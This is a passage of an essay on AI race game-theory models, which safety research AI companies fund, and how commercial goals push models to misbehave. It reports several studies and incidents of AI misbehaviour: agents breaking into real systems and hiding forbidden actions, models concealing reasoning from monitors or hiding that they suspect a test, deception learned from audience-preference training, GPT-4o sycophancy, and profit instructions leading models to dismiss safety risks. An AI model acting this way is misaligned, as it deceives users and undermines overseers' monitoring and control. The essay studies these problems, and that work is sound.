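This equilibrium has a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams had chosen full safety, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25. But full safety is not an equilibrium, because either team could cut safety slightly and gain twice as much as it lost.

For any number of teams n, the safety level without information is µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams make each one more careless because a team that will probably lose anyway bears less of the risk it adds. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

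| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk depends heavily on the enmity between teams and on what they know about capabilities. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability, so the leader cuts safety just enough to deter this. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. A smaller lead means less safety, so a race is dangerous when everyone knows it is close. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own, but it can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's,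 as in the rows with an enmity of 0.5.

Adding more teams can lower the risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

People behave somewhat like the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The 2013 model doesn't include such responses, because each team chooses once and never sees the others react.

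### What the newer models change

Three models from 2026 replace the single choice of a safety level with more realistic company decisions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They confirm that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI more dangerous above that number, but safer as well as earlier below it. A tax on computing could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

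Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of the externality from that of the contest for the prize. In the paper's model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. Under a common rule that maximised the three companies' joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

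The difference comes from how much safety a company demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. For example, a rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which compensates the companies for getting their returns later. A company that counts only its own third of the danger demands a reduction of 0.0075. If being early also improves its chance of the prize, it demands about 0.083.

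Abolishing the prize for speed would lower the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each company count all the danger it creates would lower it to 33%. On these figures, competing for the prize adds more risk than the externality, although each makes the other worse. Averaged over the two orders in which they could be removed, the competition accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

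These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing into capability research and then chose the contest strength that would produce this share. The result shows how strong the contest must be if companies are racing that fast, so a reader who doubts that they are can also doubt that the contest is that strong.

Another result is that requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5% would reduce the risk only from 75% to 54%, because safer models would make it worthwhile for companies to go faster. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race. The accord provides for audits but does not limit speed.

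Models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only when the prize is large compared with what a company keeps if it loses. When the prize is smaller, they speed up. Even when rivals do slow down, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

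*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously observe and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. Each firm can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they cannot both keep racing, because either would gain by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes.

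Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. In the simplest case, the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Pacing is then stable once the risk rate reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is stable until the risk rate exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, the firms could do either. This range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

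This model also reverses the 2013 result about information. A firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, a team could use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how careless to be, but firms that can respond over time can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its word. Frontier companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the newer assumption that firms can respond over time seems better.

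### When restraint is stable

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, acknowledging that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, a related game, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Companies in a stag hunt would therefore mainly need reassurance that the others will keep to an agreement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for breaking it.

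Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition that distinguishes the two. Their players are two countries, but the condition applies equally to companies. Each player either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by cutting back on safety. The first to finish receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

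Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of k = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The players are in a prisoner's dilemma if k is greater than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, then k is 16 and a player's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Shared cost | Player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 34 |
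| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a player does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When the cost is 30, accelerating is better only if the rival also accelerates, so a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than k/c (here 16/30, or 53%) likely to hold back.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, most of which change this threshold or the trust needed to meet it. They are greater trust, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats alone, and a large loss when everyone cheats. In the example, raising the shared loss from 30 to 40 lowers the required trust from 53% to 40%, and so does reducing the winner's gain from 100 to 80. A promise can also help. In 2018 OpenAI promised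 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, which would have given such a project less to lose by being cautious.

Companies also interact repeatedly, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. But if one breakthrough could put a company years ahead, the last round may come without warning, and cooperation becomes as hard as in a game played only once. Using a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues similarly find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development earns good returns in the meantime.

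According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, building alone is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of winning exceeds the expected harm of doom, compared with a world in which nobody builds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to hold back if the others do, once the chance of doom passes 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more.

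The companies may already be in a stag hunt, by their own estimates. That would explain why Altman and Musk agreed so quickly when Amodei called for a slowdown. It would also mean the companies are wrong to treat the race as inescapable. But whether they are in a stag hunt depends on what every important player believes, and one rival who puts the risk at 0.1% can keep the others racing. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a pause, during which each company would have to keep paying for its computing.

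### Executives would die too

The one-firm example suggests that AI companies would spend too little on safety even though a catastrophe would kill the people who run them. If thirty executives each value their own life at $1 billion, L rises from $1 trillion to $1.03 trillion, and safety spending rises from $23.0 billion to $23.3 billion. If they each value it at $100 billion, the firm would spend about $37 billion, still little more than half of what society would want.

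Executives may join a race to build superintelligence even if no sum of money would compensate them for dying. They already accept some risk of death when they fly in helicopters, and in a race they need only weigh the danger their own decision adds. Suppose that rivals will build a superintelligence anyway, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that joining them raises this to 21%. An executive who joins takes on one additional percentage point of risk in exchange for a chance at the prize. Dziuda uses this reasoning to explain why companies in her model continue to race when the expected value of AGI is negative.

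*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit every player equally. The harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out of the decision. This creates a "suicide region" in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. This could not happen if a disaster harmed only the unsafe player, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model in which that player loses its own gains.

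The cancellation also appears in the table of payoffs above. If the rival accelerates, both players bear the shared loss whatever the first player does, so the loss can affect that player's choice only if the rival holds back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, so the result holds only for a player who no longer expects the rival to hold back. It is less convincing for a company in the lead, whose slowdown gives its rivals less reason to hurry.

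Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The training pauses of 2026 count against this prediction, although they were only partial.

Fear of death can even be a reason to build superintelligence sooner. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that its early arrival could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. An executive of sixty who believes this has more reason to hurry than one of thirty, who is more likely to live through a delay.

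### Would states or nonprofits do better?

The prize in these models need not be money. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be scientists who want to be first, and the players in the RAND model are governments. Real governments also talk as if they are in a race. In September 2026, according to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The ambition to build AGI therefore does not depend on the profit motive, although hardly any of those programmes could pay for a frontier model today.

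The prospect of profit attracts investors, who will fund a third or fourth company that hopes to overtake the first. In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. A for-profit developer's losses are also limited, because a bankrupt company owes nothing more. A government has more to lose, and if it counted a quarter of the $100 trillion loss as its own, it would spend about $55 billion on safety in the one-firm example. The remaining risk would be 0.04%, compared with 1% for the company.

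A state could also merge its companies into one project, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But rival states are likely to fear each other more than rival companies do. In the table of disaster risks, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, the same as two states with an enmity of 1. Replacing companies with hostile states could therefore cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors. State projects would probably be more secret too, which would make restraint harder to verify. They would have no customers to lose, and the people they harmed might struggle to sue them.

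Some scholars doubt that states would gain from racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that governments may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, Bessent's reasoning is partly self-fulfilling. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of competing states includes cumulative catastrophic risks. Cooperation is easier in a commercial race, because companies can share money by contract, whereas governments would find it much harder to share military superiority.

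A nonprofit has no shareholders to reward, but its founders may still want to win because they believe they are more careful than their rivals. This belief produces enmity just as greed does. In Gan's model, three developers that gain nothing from being first still run a 12% risk, twice the level under the common rule, because each ignores the danger it creates for the other two. To remove this part of the problem, a nonprofit would have to count harm to everyone as its own loss, and it would also need enough computing power to matter.

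Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a public project that competes with the companies but puts safety before speed. In their model, such a project can offer a safer route to AGI and make the private firms more cautious. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is now developing something similar. The approach presumably works only if the public project has a real chance of finishing first, since companies have little reason to adjust to a competitor they expect to beat. Judging by the prices in Anthropic's prospectus, few governments could afford a project with that chance.

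## Which alignment research companies pay for

Companies choose which kinds of safety research to fund as well as how much, but the race models treat safety as a single quantity. Research on following instructions, reliability and resisting misuse pays for itself because it improves a product that people already use. Research on detecting power-seeking, systems that are safe by design or interactions among many AI systems brings most of its benefit only once AI is far more capable.

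Suppose a company is considering two projects that cost $100 million each. One makes its assistant more reliable, which brings in $300 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The other, on power-seeking, brings in no revenue but lowers the probability by 0.005 percentage points. If the company would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the reliability project is worth $310 million to it and the power-seeking project $50 million, which is less than it costs, so the company funds only the reliability work. If society would lose $100 trillion, the reliability project is worth $1.3 billion to society and the power-seeking project $5 billion. The company could have a large alignment budget and still leave out the project that would reduce the danger most.

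### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the technical research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the single category that best fitted its title and abstract, and used a language model to check the results.

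| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of work that people struggle to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
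| Power-seeking | Understand and reduce any tendency to gather power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create simple examples of misalignment and test remedies on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
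| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and robustness, which improve products most directly, account for 41 of the 80 papers. Power-seeking, safety by design, model organisms, multi-agent safety and control together account for six.

Because companies keep some of their research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps with all three, since it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. The same category includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the methods that bring these benefits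 sooner.

Robustness research lets companies sell AI for surgery, driving and other uses where mistakes can cause serious harm. Companies probably do more of it than the ten papers suggest, because they may withhold defences that would help attackers if published. They have less incentive to do interpretability research. It can attract talented staff and may help engineers build better models, but few customers notice it. Companies might also fear that progress would make it practical for governments to demand explanations of AI decisions. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the high count may reflect that company's history more than market incentives.

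Companies have a reason to research safety evaluations but less reason to do it rigorously. They want tests that satisfy regulators and let them describe their models as safe, and an easy test can do both. They may even have an incentive to avoid research on curbing power-seeking. An agent that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goal persistently. Researchers associate these tendencies with power-seeking, but suppressing them could make the product worse.

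Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms (models that researchers misalign on purpose) unless somebody else paid for the work. They deliberately left the values of founders and staff out of this analysis. The prediction looks too pessimistic about model organisms at least, since Anthropic now tests its auditing tools on them.

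### The harms of products already on sale

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined more papers and a wider range of harms. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses. In much of the analysis, they credited each institution with only its share of a paper that had authors at several institutions.

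The companies wrote 383 of the safety papers, about 15% of their generative AI papers, and the universities wrote 795, about 12% of theirs. By this measure, the companies do not look especially neglectful. But their safety work increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, and only academics still give much attention to ethics and bias. About 4% of the companies' papers deal with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or business liabilities such as hallucinations and copyright.

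Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons not to investigate harms that could slow sales or invite regulation. These include present-day harms, such as those from persuasive chatbots and bad medical advice, so the idea that companies look after the present and neglect the future is too simple. The externality argument fits this finding better than a simple preference for quick results does, because a company can lack an incentive to study even an existing problem if it mostly harms other people.

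But the figure for universities, which have no product to protect, is only 6%. Profit can therefore explain only part of the gap, unless universities would do much more with better access to data. Strauss and colleagues think access is a serious obstacle, since only the companies can see users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results. Even the companies don't always study all the usage they can see. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using its app but not businesses that connect to its models directly.

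### Staff, spending and computing

Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will seem more devoted to safety than it is. Staff numbers, budgets and shares of computing power would be better measures, but little of this data is public.

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. This is only one case, but it shows why an announced budget is weak evidence of spending.

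More recent numbers measure output. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts by the alignment team, 35 by the interpretability team and 39 by a team that stress-tests models. It gives no comparable number for the people who train Claude, so we can't use it to work out safety's share of the company's work. Even a complete budget would be hard to divide between safety and product work because, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the same team tries to keep future models harmless and develops the ideal personality for today's assistant.

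Critics have tried to judge the balance between safety and capability by looking at capability. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed things about Anthropic that he thought conflicted with its mission, including its heavy spending on computing to accelerate AI research and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Without a safety figure to compare with Calvin's, outsiders cannot tell how far the company's spending favours capability, so Premise 3 lacks the evidence that would test it most directly.

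### The case that safety sells

AI companies have good commercial reasons to pay for alignment research. A business that lets an AI agent read its email, change its code or move its money needs the agent to do what the business intends. This reliability becomes more valuable as AI companies try to sell agents that work more independently.

Misbehaviour also costs a company money if it forces the company to pause training or hold back products. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company in that position has a strong reason to finish the safety and security work, because it loses sales until it does.

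Safety research has repeatedly proved useful for products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for ChatGPT. Pachocki gives another example in which safety and commercial interests coincided. OpenAI's reasoning models work through problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewarded steps that looked good, a model could learn to hide bad intentions. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the steps presentable. This also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on the reasoning.

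Interpretability may be becoming commercially valuable too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Amodei has said that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers value an explanation for a decision.

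Companies can also move quickly when the goal is concrete. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company finished in October, almost three months early.

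Amodei makes a broader version of the argument, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a frontier company that builds AI responsibly shows it can be done and puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. In his reply to Calvin, however, he emphasised safety measures that had been very costly commercially, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for state regulation when it was politically risky. These measures would not have been costly if customers had fully rewarded them, so they are better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pay for safety at a commercial loss than that the market rewards it. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

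### Failures that customers cannot see

The market rewards work on goal alignment but leaves out value alignment. Pachocki describes goal alignment work as extremely relevant in practice, and customers can judge the results every day. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value alignment. Future systems have to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, and customers can't easily check that.

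The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. The first step towards safety in his paper *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) is to make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs, which is roughly what customers pay for. Two models could behave identically whenever people could catch and correct them, even if only one would go rogue once correction became impossible. Until then, they would get the same reviews and earn the same revenue, so no customer would pay more for the safer model.

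The market can reward good behaviour on dangerous inputs only if the methods that produce good behaviour on safe inputs also work on dangerous ones. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it. He describes two main approaches to alignment training. The first rewards a model for following written principles, but it depends on how well the training covers the situations the model will meet. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but still violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. The second approach uses carefully chosen text to give a model good dispositions, but if the company then trains the model hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit them.

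Automation could give companies an abundance of research on the alignment problems that are easiest to measure, widening the gap between what they can measure and what they need to know. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept improving their scores on public safety tests. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. This is good news for alignment and should make the work cheaper for any company. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks can measure, which they contrast with tasks such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot reliably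 judge.

A defender of the market could reply that milder failures usually come before serious ones. The incidents of 2026 support this, since AI agents broke into real systems while people could still stop them, and the companies then had a commercial reason to investigate. Research on control has also expanded. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it up to July 2024, but Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* now lists work on models that deliberately do poor alignment research and on the blind spots of AI monitors. As models became more capable, control went from a future concern to a practical problem for companies that use agents in their own research.

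This works for failures that people notice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can reveal what a model leaves out of its written output. One copy of the model turns its internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text, so the text must carry useful information. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well for that reason alone, and its developer then gets no warning.

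The companies acknowledge such limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If they do, the milder failure that would have persuaded a company to fund the research may never occur. Evan Hubinger has acknowledged that Anthropic, despite its commercial success with current models, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is consistent with this concern.

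### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team offers the clearest recent example of a move towards quicker results. The team had long concentrated on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

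None of the reasons Lindsey gives for the change is commercial. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Monitoring is also becoming harder because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools that inspect internal activity could catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks feasible.

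Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Google can fund long projects from its advertising profits, so the change at both companies suggests that scientific reasons mattered more than either company's need for money. Commercial influence is still possible, because both companies sell models and benefit from tools that help them release new ones.

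Competition could still have shaped the decision without anyone thinking about sales. If superintelligence were thirty years away, a team could spend ten years on a full theory of neural networks. Pachocki wants most attention to go to the next few years, when he expects jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. On that timetable, an 18-month project is fairly long, and a researcher who cares only about safety might sensibly abandon the ten-year plan. So competition may reduce long-term research even at a company that funds its safety teams generously.

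A strict limit on capability would change this calculation. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If OpenAI does hold back a model until its monitors are good enough, better monitoring becomes worth whatever the company would earn by proceeding, so research that customers never asked for gains commercial value. Anthropic's pause on general releases could have the same effect. But a company that sets its own limit can end the delay by relaxing the standard or choosing an easier test, which may be much cheaper than solving the problem.

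## How commercial goals can make a model misbehave

The commercial aims of the companies that train and use models may push those models towards bad behaviour, which would make gaps in alignment research matter more. These aims can influence a model through its training or its instructions. For example, a shop that wants more sales can train its model on the pitches customers preferred, or it can leave the model unchanged and tell it to sell as much as possible.

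Commercial goals can influence a model through its training or its instructions. Training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so anything it learns, including habits nobody intended, persists in later conversations. An instruction is text that the business can read and delete. Frontier companies do most of the training, but the businesses that rent their models write many of the instructions, so a careful developer can still sell to a bank that writes careless instructions.

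### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

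They then tested the models on 1,024 new items in each setting and used GPT-4o to look for misleading claims. The variant produced these results:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against its original version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
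| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

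The paper's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is correct, but it reflects an increase from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49 for Qwen. Some of the other headline findings pair results from different models. For example, the 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama, while the accompanying 22% rise in disinformation came from Qwen.

Success and deception did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, election disinformation did not change on average, but misleading sales pitches still increased.

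The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. But they only read the pitches, whereas a customer who receives the wrong watch case can return it and leave a bad review. A company that trained on those reactions might get a more honest model.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

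OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update led ChatGPT to flatter users more. The company trains a model by scoring its responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

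*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in a trial liked the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. But before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between good trial results and the unease of a few experts, and it decided to launch.

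OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and one found that ChatGPT described a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That version was also too flattering, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

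Nearly 50 people reportedly had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. The extent to which chatbots cause such crises is disputed.

OpenAI tracked how often people returned because it needed a growing business, and it overruled staff who had doubts partly because of that measure. The profit motive therefore played some part, although a nonprofit might have used the same thumbs-up signal. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had warned earlier that relying too heavily on users' preferences could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the method because it had made GPT-4o so popular.

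### Telling a model to maximise profit

An instruction can change a model's judgement without further training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models in the role of financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, the model read one of three documents about a possible safety problem, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Each document included reassurance from one of the company's experts.

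In a third of the trials, the model had no stated objective. In the rest, its instructions included the sentence "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned it against both raising trivial issues and missing serious ones. In half of those trials, the instructions also described the consequences of each mistake. In total, So ran 3,600 trials, 50 for each combination of model, document and instruction.

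The profit goal made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the expert's reassurance, or 5.4 points when the instructions listed the costs. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the goal, 60.5% with it, and 66.0% with both the goal and the costs listed. They almost always acknowledged the risk, with or without the goal, but the share that used a financial argument to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36% with the goal.

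These answers were not necessarily wrong, because So deliberately chose documents on which a competent reviewer could go either way, and found that every model flagged obvious dangers. The answers are still worrying for a company's directors, who would hear about fewer borderline cases and would not know what they had missed.

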